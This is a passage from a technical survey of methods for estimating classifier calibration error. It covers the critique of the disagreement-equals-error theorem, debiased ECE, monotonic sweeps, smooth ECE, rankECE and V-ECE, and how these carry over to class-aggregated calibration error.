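Kirsch and Gal argue that the theorem follows almost immediately from the definition. Class-aggregated calibration means that S and T have the same distribution, so they have the same mean. They also point out that the "disagreement rate" is the ensemble's prediction of its own error, because 1 − E[T] is the error rate it would have if its probabilities were correct. The theorem therefore does not need an ensemble. Jiang and colleagues also note that it applies to a single network if two labels are drawn at random from its output probabilities.

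The theorem is valid, but its short proof relies heavily on the assumption of calibration. Kirsch and Gal's more damaging objection is that the method is circular. The bound is useful only if CACE is small on the new data, and checking this requires the labels that the method was meant to replace. Anyone who has the labels can compute the test error directly, without choosing bins. With 1,000 labeled images and an error rate of 0.3, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.014.

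One could avoid the circularity by assuming that CACE stays the same on new data. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They evaluated the networks on CIFAR-10's test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They started with the images on which the ensemble disagreed least, then gradually included those with more disagreement and recalculated each measure.

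ECE, CACE and the class-wise error all rose on both datasets as images with more disagreement were included, and all three were worse on CINIC-10. Kirsch and Gal saw the same pattern with ensembles of pretrained networks on ImageNet and PACS. Part of the rise in CACE is unavoidable, because CACE cannot exceed twice the expected test error and so must be small on images that nearly all the networks classify correctly. Even so, a low CACE on easy images is weak evidence that it will be low on hard ones, where an estimate of the error matters most.

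The gap between error and disagreement leveled off while CACE kept rising, and test error grew almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal conclude that disagreement and error are linked but that these calibration measures do not explain the link.

#### Votes or averaged probabilities?

Kirsch and Gal also compared two ensembles of the same 25 networks, one that counted votes and one that averaged probabilities. The averaged probabilities were better calibrated. They suggest this is because each network's probabilities are better calibrated than its one-hot votes.

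This does not make averaging better for estimating error from disagreement. With averages, 1 − E[T] also includes each network's own uncertainty, so it is no longer the rate at which the networks' top predictions differ. The matching error rate is the error of a label drawn at random from the averaged probabilities, and in this experiment that rate was higher overall than with votes.

Neither version estimates the error of the ensemble's top prediction. If a calibrated two-class ensemble always gives one class a probability of 0.7, a label drawn at random from its probabilities is wrong 42% of the time, but the top prediction is wrong 30% of the time. For vote shares, the GDE estimates the error of a typical member. The average of 1 minus the top confidence estimates the error of the combined prediction, but again only if the ensemble is calibrated.

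#### What Jiang and colleagues concede

Jiang and colleagues added a discussion of circularity to the final version of their paper after seeing a draft of the critique. They acknowledge that they cannot say in advance when an ensemble will be calibrated, and that checking CACE with labeled data would defeat the purpose. They also say CACE gives only a loose bound, perhaps because of limited data or because the theory needs refinement.

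They do suggest that calibration can perhaps be assumed when the test data resemble the training data. Their results on CIFAR-10 support this reasonably well, but the gap of 0.09 on CIFAR-100 suggests that the assumption is unsafe for networks trained on the same data. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that this line of work also does not establish when independently trained models will agree.

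### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly test whether agreement can rank models, which is easier than estimating their error. A method whose estimates were always half the true error would still rank models perfectly.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting performance without labels from the new data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets that differed from the training data. The ranking from one method, which used agreement between models, had a correlation above 0.7 with the true ranking on 20 of the datasets, including 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The correlation was negative on two medical datasets, at −0.64 for tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17) and −0.53 for chest X-rays (CheXpert), so models that agreed more tended to be less accurate on them.

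They also measured CACE on two of the datasets, ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes) and RxRx1 (microscope images of cells), and it was far higher on both than on ordinary ImageNet images. Agreement still ranked the models well, with a correlation of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, even though CACE was much higher on RxRx1. CACE is therefore a poor guide to whether agreement will rank models correctly, although this does not contradict its bound on the gap.

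Accuracy estimates for language models can also rank the models well but measure their accuracy poorly. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tests two methods that estimate the accuracy of several models without labels. Both ranked the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but overestimated every model's accuracy, by 0.14 and 0.10 on average. Shared mistakes would produce such overestimates, though the methods do more than count disagreements.

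Another way to measure disagreement is to sample several answers from one language model. The GDE would then mean that two sampled answers differ as often as a single answer is wrong. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that agreement between samples tracks accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions that agreement is not a probability of being correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that agreement and correctness on individual questions are positively correlated in all twelve settings, but never above 0.6. The GDE could still hold on average, but trusting every answer on which the samples agree would mean accepting many wrong answers.

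A model that is confidently wrong will often give the same wrong answer again. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) therefore measures how improbable one model's answer is under a different model. This may catch errors that repeated sampling misses, but the GDE does not apply to this measure, because the theorem assumes that both predictions come from the same distribution.

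Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, tried the reverse, using label-free estimates of accuracy to correct calibration. The networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. Bahi shows that, in a simplified model, accuracy on the new data is enough to determine the right temperature. The correction with standard label-free estimates of that accuracy halved the calibration gap on simulated shifts but was unreliable on five real graphs. A single temperature chosen with the true labels worked on all five.

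## Which estimators reduce the distortion, and how well do they work?

Sampling noise usually raises a binned calibration error and cancellation lowers it, so an estimate corrected for only one of them can still be wrong. The usual ECE, which averages absolute gaps, has no unbiased estimator. Berta and colleagues show this for a two-class classifier that always outputs 0.5. If the positive class has a true frequency of θ, the calibration error is |θ − ½|. The expected value of any estimate based on n labels is a polynomial in θ, but |θ − ½| is not a polynomial because it has a kink at ½. The squared error (θ − ½)² is a polynomial, and two labels are enough to estimate it without bias, which is why corrections for squared gaps are cleaner than those for absolute gaps.

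### Subtracting the noise from each bin

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, study a correction that two meteorological papers proposed in 2012. On average, the squared gap in a bin exceeds the true squared gap by the sampling variance of the bin's accuracy. The correction estimates that variance and subtracts it:

corrected squared gap = (acc − conf)² − acc(1 − acc)/(n − 1),

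where n is the number of predictions in the bin. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the subtracted term right on average.

In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the sparsest bin has 50 images, a mean confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.48. Its squared gap is 0.07² = 0.0049, and the estimated noise is 0.48 × 0.52/49 = 0.0051. Noise alone can therefore explain the whole gap. The three bins compare as follows:

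| Images | Squared gap | Estimated noise | Corrected squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0049 | 0.0051 | −0.0002 |
| 150 | 0.0025 | 0.0011 | 0.0014 |
| 800 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 |

Weighting the bins by size, summing and taking the square root gives a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.038 with the correction, compared with 0.044 without it. The negative value in the first row has to stay in the sum, because replacing negative values with zero bin by bin would bring back part of the upward bias.

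The correction removes the average effect of noise but not its variation. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 1,000 predictions near 0.9 and 15 equal-mass bins, the uncorrected squared error averages 0.00135, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of 0.037. The corrected value averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The square root of 0.0005 is 0.022, and errors much smaller than this still cannot be detected reliably with a test set of this size.

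Kumar and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the number of predictions needed to estimate the squared error to within 50%. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that number grows in proportion to the number of bins B without the correction, and to √B with it. Going from 25 to 100 bins therefore takes four times as much data without the correction and twice as much with it. The uncorrected biases are all upward, so they add up, while the errors that remain after correction have different signs and partly cancel. The proof assumes independent labels and a classifier with B possible outputs, none much rarer than the average.

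The correction was tested with a VGG-16 image network on CIFAR-10, using the estimate from 7,000 images as the reference and drawing smaller samples from the same images. With 100 bins per class, the corrected estimates were much closer to the reference than the uncorrected ones. With ten bins, the results were mixed, although the correction avoided very bad estimates.

For absolute gaps, Kumar and colleagues propose a simulation that they call a heuristic. It draws new accuracies for each bin from a normal distribution around the observed accuracy, measures how much this raises the ECE, and subtracts the rise. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this gave better estimates than the uncorrected ECE. But the simulation adds noise to gaps that already contain noise, so it underestimates the bias of a well-calibrated classifier. If the true gaps are zero, the added noise doubles the variance, which multiplies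 the average absolute gap by √2, and the method subtracts only 41% of the bias. With 15 bins and 1,000 predictions near 0.9, the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier would fall only from 0.029 to 0.017.

Neither version detects errors that cancel inside a bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any choice of bins, there is a population in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. On 25,000 ImageNet images, they also estimated the error of a recalibrated VGG-16 network at about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They attribute the rise to errors that had cancelled in the wider bins, although finer bins also add noise to any uncorrected estimate.

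One solution is to change the classifier by fitting a smooth correction to its confidences, dividing the results into equal-mass bins, and outputting only the average of each bin. The new classifier has B possible outputs, so each can have its own bin, and overconfidence at one output cannot cancel underconfidence at another. An ensemble's vote shares also take a limited number of values. With a separate bin for each share, the corrected squared calibration error of the top predictions estimates the ensemble's true squared calibration error, although middling shares may be too rare for the estimator's guarantee to apply.

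A small corrected value does not guarantee that a model is calibrated. *T-Cal* (2022), a paper on calibration tests, computed the corrected measure for recalibrated networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The values were typically very small and had no clear relation to the test results.

### Adding bins while accuracy keeps rising

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, let the data determine the number of bins. Their "monotonic sweep" starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time, as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next higher one:

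| Bins | Accuracy, from lowest to highest confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74, 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.68, 0.88, 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.66, 0.82, 0.91, 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.64, 0.78, 0.91, 0.90, 0.97 |

With five bins, accuracy drops from 0.91 to 0.90, so the sweep stops and computes the calibration error with four.

The sweep method assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so it treats any observed drop as noise. Roelofs and colleagues argue that this assumption should hold for networks trained with cross-entropy. If it does not, the sweep stops adding bins too early. Suppose a classifier is always right on 550 inputs with a confidence of 0.52 and always wrong on 450 inputs with a confidence of 0.58. Accuracy already falls between bins when there are only two, so the sweep uses a single bin and reports a calibration error of 0.003, while the true average error is 0.525.

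Roelofs and colleagues compared estimators on artificial test sets for which they knew the true calibration error. They generated 1,000 sets for each setting from smooth curves fitted to the confidences and accuracies of ten image networks. Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for the ordinary measure, the debiased measure and the sweep. The advantage was smaller for ImageNet, where the confidences were less crowded near 1. With equal-mass bins, the average absolute bias was 0.35 percentage points for the sweep and 0.50 for the debiased measure with 15 bins.

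For perfectly calibrated classifiers, the debiased measure instead had lower bias than the sweep. The sweep chose more than four bins, although four or fewer would have been best. The better choice therefore depends on how well calibrated the classifier is, which is what the user is trying to find out. Roelofs and colleagues consider the difference between the two methods minor compared with the advantage of either over the ordinary ECE with equal-width bins.

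The simulations suit the sweep because every fitted accuracy curve rises with confidence. The fits were also approximate. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the usual measure was 6.7% on the real data and averaged 8.4% on the simulated data. A difference of 0.15 percentage points between two estimators may therefore not hold on real networks. In another test, the sweep selected the best of three recalibration methods for seven of the ten networks, and the ordinary ECE did so for three. The same reservation applies to this result because the researchers used the same kind of fitted curve to identify the best method.

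The sweep also detected miscalibration more often than the ordinary ECE, but neither could detect small errors in small test sets. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, detecting an error of two percentage points required more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500 predictions, only errors above ten points were reliably detectable.

### Resampling labels and images

A simulation with the classifier's own probabilities can find the noise floor without a formula:

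1. For each test input, draw an artificial label from the classifier's probability vector.
2. Compute the calibration error with these labels and the same binning rule.
3. Repeat this many times, for instance 1,000.

The classifier is perfectly calibrated for the artificial labels, so the average result is its noise floor. The share of results at least as high as the real one is a p-value for the hypothesis of perfect calibration. Kull and colleagues used this kind of test in the experiment described earlier. The test accounts for the actual confidences, bins and sample size, and works equally well for measures such as MCE that have no convenient formula.

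*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) presents a more general form, consistency resampling, which draws the labels from any assumed relation between outputs and true frequencies. With an estimate of the real relation, it shows how much the result varies for a miscalibrated classifier. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, consistency resampling can work with smaller datasets than the ordinary bootstrap needs, but only with such an estimate.

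The ordinary bootstrap resamples test inputs with replacement, keeps their real labels, and assumes no relation between confidence and accuracy. It estimates the spread of the ECE estimate but does not remove its bias. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, each bootstrap sample adds about as much noise as the original test set contains, so the bootstrap ECE averages about √2 times the original ECE. In the example with 15 bins and 1,000 predictions, the original ECE averages 0.029 and the bootstrap ECE about 0.041. The bootstrap interval can lie entirely above the true value of zero, which makes the ordinary bootstrap a poor test of calibration.

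*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) warns that comparing models by their estimated errors can be very misleading if one ignores this randomness, particularly with biased estimators. It derives unbiased estimators for a different family of measures, which use kernels (functions that measure how similar two outputs are) to look for patterns in the errors across full probability vectors. Unbiased estimates make models easier to compare, but these don't estimate ECE, so their values are not interchangeable with ECE values.

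### Smoothing instead of binning

Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a moving average. It takes the difference between each outcome (0 or 1) and its confidence, and spreads it over nearby confidence values with a bell-shaped curve centered at that confidence. The measure is the absolute area under the sum of these curves, divided by the number of predictions. The width of the curve, called the bandwidth, takes the place of the bin width. Smooth ECE sets it automatically by searching for the bandwidth that equals the resulting error.

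Errors of opposite sign can still cancel in smooth ECE if they are closer together than the bandwidth. In the extreme case from Nixon and colleagues, the true ECE is 0.465, but ten equal-width bins give 0.003. Smooth ECE gives about 0.105 because the groups at 0.52 and 0.58 overlap heavily at the bandwidth it uses.

Smooth ECE reflects how far the predictions are from a calibrated set of predictions. Here, changing every confidence to 0.55 would make the classifier calibrated, and no confidence would move by more than 0.03. The low value may therefore be reasonable for a user who wants to know this distance, but it is far too low for one who wants the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

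*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that the reliability diagrams that accompany smooth ECE do not show how well a classifier separates the classes. In the paper's ImageNet comparison, the diagrams still exposed one flawed recalibration method, but they made it harder to choose between histogram binning and isotonic regression.

A related method adds random noise to the logits before measuring calibration error. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proves that its estimate approaches the population value of this smoothed measure as the test set grows, with an expected error of order 1/√(nσ) for n predictions and noise of scale σ. Halving σ to resolve finer detail therefore requires twice as much data for the same precision. The paper compares choosing σ to choosing a bandwidth, so the method still involves a trade-off between resolution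 and noise.

#### Kernel estimates of accuracy

Other kernel methods estimate the true class frequencies for each prediction by averaging the labels of other test inputs, giving more weight to inputs with similar predictions. They then average the distance between these estimates and the classifier's probabilities. With a suitable kernel, this works for full probability vectors, where binning would be impractical.

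The kernel estimator counts noise in its estimated frequencies as miscalibration. If a calibrated classifier outputs 0.80 and the weighted average of the neighboring labels happens to be 0.76, the estimator records an error of 0.04. A wider kernel reduces the noise but mixes predictions that may need different corrections.

In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one such estimator had the lowest bias of all those tested for perfectly calibrated classifiers, but by far the highest for realistic, miscalibrated ones. They suggest that its kernel and bandwidth rule suited the artificial data of the original paper but not the skewed confidences of real networks.

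#### Comparing neighboring predictions

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* estimates the squared calibration error in two-class problems without bins or bandwidths. It sorts the predictions by confidence, subtracts each confidence from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one, and averages the products. Chance errors in neighboring labels are independent, so their products average to zero, which leaves the calibration error that the neighbors share.

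This rankECE gives 0.218 when applied to the correctness of the top predictions in Nixon and colleagues' extreme case, where the true squared error is 0.219. Its expected value never exceeds the true squared error, and for most realistic accuracy curves the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It fails when the error changes sign so rapidly that neighbors in the list often have opposite errors. In the paper's experiments on simulated data and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, it was closer to the true or reference error than the binned estimates were.

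### Measuring how much a recalibrator helps

V-ECE, the 2026 method of Berta and colleagues, estimates calibration error by trying to correct it with a recalibrator, a function that maps the classifier's output to adjusted probabilities. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, no recalibrator can improve its expected score. Otherwise, the largest possible improvement equals its calibration error, provided the score matches the kind of error being measured.

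V-ECE splits the test set into five parts, fits a recalibrator on four, measures the improvement on the fifth, and averages over the five choices of held-out part. An imperfect recalibrator achieves less than the full possible improvement, and V-ECE never scores a recalibrator on the data used to fit it, so the expected estimate is at most the true calibration error. Sampling noise can still push an individual estimate above the true error.

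For the absolute error in two-class problems, let p be the predicted probability of the positive class, and let y be 1 if that class occurs and 0 otherwise. An input contributes y − p to the average if the recalibrator returns a value above p, and p − y if it returns a value below p, so the estimate uses only the direction of the correction. The squared error is estimated from the reduction in the Brier score, which depends on the exact value the recalibrator returns.

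Suppose a classifier outputs 0.80 and the true frequency is 0.70, so that the absolute error is 0.10 and the squared error is 0.01:

| Recalibrator's output | Expected estimate, absolute error | Expected estimate, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.0075 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.0300 |
| 0.82 | −0.10 | −0.0044 |

A crude recalibrator can therefore measure the absolute error well. It will often get the direction of the error wrong where the classifier is nearly calibrated, but those mistakes have little effect on the estimate.

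The default recalibrator applies temperature scaling and then up to 100 small decision trees to correct the remaining miscalibration. It takes about two seconds per 1,000 predictions on a laptop. V-ECE sets negative totals to zero, which brings those estimates closer to the true error. However, the expected value of the estimate can then slightly exceed the true error when the classifier is almost calibrated. The procedure can also estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

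### A benchmark with known errors

Berta and colleagues compared V-ECE with other estimators on 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers. These came from eight kinds of model, trained on 22 binary and 21 multiclass tabular datasets. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 examples.

To know the true error, they replaced the real labels with simulated ones. For each classifier, they trained TabICLv2, a general model for tabular data, to predict the real labels from the classifier's outputs on separate data. They treated its predictions on the test set as the true class frequencies and drew three sets of labels from them. They then used each estimator to estimate the error from the classifier's outputs and one set of simulated labels.

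#### Results for two classes

Estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data mostly overestimated the error. For the absolute error, most of them exceeded the true value on 69 to 98% of the draws, while the V-ECE variants did so on 13 to 34%. V-ECE tended to underestimate the error, with a median estimate of 84% of the true value.

Less biased estimators were not always more accurate. The ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied in accuracy with the default V-ECE, and a V-ECE variant with a simple three-parameter recalibrator was slightly more accurate than both. The true calibration errors were small (median 0.012), so there was little miscalibration for a more flexible recalibrator to detect.

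The paper's appendix partly disagrees with its main text. It gives ranges of 72 to 98% and 6 to 27% for the share of overestimates, and lists equal-mass ECE as significantly less accurate than V-ECE. Both versions support the contrast in bias, but the tie in accuracy between the two estimators is less certain.

The main text and appendix also differ on whether V-ECE estimates the squared error better than the debiased measure of Kumar and colleagues. The main text reports that V-ECE was significantly more accurate, but the appendix shows no significant difference. V-ECE typically underestimated the true squared error, recovering a median of less than half of it, whereas the appendix gives a median of 97% for the debiased measure. The debiased measure therefore remains the better choice here for an estimate that is not systematically high or low.

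#### Results for several classes

V-ECE was the most accurate estimator for all three multiclass errors in the benchmark. Its median estimate of the absolute error was 72% of the true value. The kernel estimator overestimated the error on 99% of the draws. When Berta and colleagues used the same kernel predictions as a recalibrator within V-ECE, the overestimation disappeared, but the median estimate fell to 50% of the true value. The upward bias therefore came from counting noisy distances as error, and the kernel predictions also missed much of the miscalibration.

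This was a narrow contest. Four of the five multiclass estimators were versions of V-ECE, so the default had only one outside competitor.

#### Ranking models

A biased estimator can still rank models correctly if it overestimates all their errors by similar amounts. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models on each dataset by their estimated and true errors. For the binary absolute error, the average rank correlation was 0.73 for smooth ECE, 0.72 for a measure based on isotonic regression, and 0.62 for V-ECE. The first two use all the data at once. On problems with several classes, V-ECE ranked the models best, with correlations of about 0.8. The paper's tables give somewhat higher values for these correlations than its text, but the pattern is the same.

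#### What the benchmark leaves open

The benchmark's "true" frequencies are predictions from another model, and their noise may make the calibration errors more irregular than real ones and harder to recover. Many of the binary classifiers were well calibrated, so the binary results mainly describe small errors, which are difficult for every estimator. Classifiers trained on the same dataset are not independent, so the significance tests are only indicative. The benchmark used only tabular data and did not test vote shares, so it is weak evidence about voting ensembles of image networks.

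### Which corrections carry over to CACE?

Kumar, Roelofs, Berta and their colleagues did not test their methods on the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE). The multiclass error in the V-ECE benchmark concerns the full probability vector and can be large when CACE is zero. The adaptations below follow from the definition of CACE, but these studies did not test their accuracy.

#### Resampling labels

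Consistency resampling can be applied directly to class-aggregated calibration error if each image receives one artificial label, drawn from its full probability vector. Drawing "true" or "false" separately for each image-class pair would give some images several true classes and others none.

If a calibrated classifier outputs (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) for each of 100 images, and each image has one label, its CACE averages about 0.048. Drawing the 300 image-class pairs independently would give an average of about 0.080. A measured CACE of 0.07 would look like ordinary noise compared with 0.080, although it is well above the correct average of 0.048.

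For a voting ensemble, the simulation draws the artificial labels from the vote shares, so a class without votes never occurs. The simulation therefore tests the calibration of that ensemble, not of the population of models it represents. An earlier example showed that two voters from a perfectly calibrated population can have a CACE of 0.42. The test would correctly reject calibration for that pair, but it would be wrong to conclude that the training procedure produces miscalibrated vote shares.

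#### Bootstrapping images

To find the standard error of CACE, one repeatedly draws N images with replacement, each with its true label and all K of its probabilities, and recomputes CACE on each sample. One draws whole images rather than individual pairs for the reason given earlier.

This bootstrap treats the ensemble's members as fixed. Drawing the members with replacement too would misrepresent how CACE varies between training runs, because duplicates leave fewer distinct members, which tends to raise CACE. Training several separate ensembles avoids this problem.

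#### Subtracting noise from pooled bins

Kumar and colleagues' formula needs changing because it assumes that labels within each bin are independent. For 200 pairs near 0.45 from 100 images, it would subtract 0.45 × 0.55/199 = 0.00124 from the squared gap. The true standard error in this example was 0.015, which gives a sampling variance of 0.015² = 0.000225, so the formula subtracts more than five times the correct amount. This would cancel a real gap of 0.03, whose square is 0.0009.

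The remedy is to compute the noise from images. For image i and bin b, let dᵢ be 1 if the probability of the true class lies in the bin and 0 otherwise, minus the sum of all the image's probabilities in that bin. Different images are independent, so the corrected squared gap is

[(Σᵢ dᵢ)² − N · s²]/n_b²,

where s² is the sample variance of dᵢ over all N images and n_b is the number of pairs in the bin. This corrects a squared version of CACE. The usual version has absolute gaps, for which no exact correction exists.

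#### Sweeps, smoothing and V-ECE

The monotonic sweep suits CACE less well because it uses equal-mass bins. With 100 classes, at least 90% of the pooled probabilities are below 0.1. Nine of ten equal-mass bins would contain only these small values, and the tenth would combine nearly all the values of interest. If the probabilities are vote shares, a bin boundary may also have to split a large group of identical values.

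Smooth ECE could pool the differences for all image-class pairs on one line, but its bandwidth depends on the size of the result. Dividing CACE by the number of pairs instead of the number of images makes it K times smaller, which would change the bandwidth and therefore how much error cancels.

V-ECE adapts more naturally. One would fit a single recalibrator to the pooled pairs, with the probability as its only input. On held-out images, each pair contributes t − p if the recalibrator raises the probability p and p − t if it lowers it, where t is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The sum of these contributions, divided by the number of held-out images, is in expectation at most the unbinned CACE. Pairs from the same image depend on each other, but the bound still holds if they all stay in the same part of the data. If some were used for fitting and others for scoring, the recalibrator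 could learn from a label it is later scored on.

This version needs no elaborate recalibrator for vote shares. The images used for fitting show whether each possible share is too high or too low, and the held-out images show by how much. Like the original CACE, it would still miss errors of opposite sign in different classes at the same vote share.
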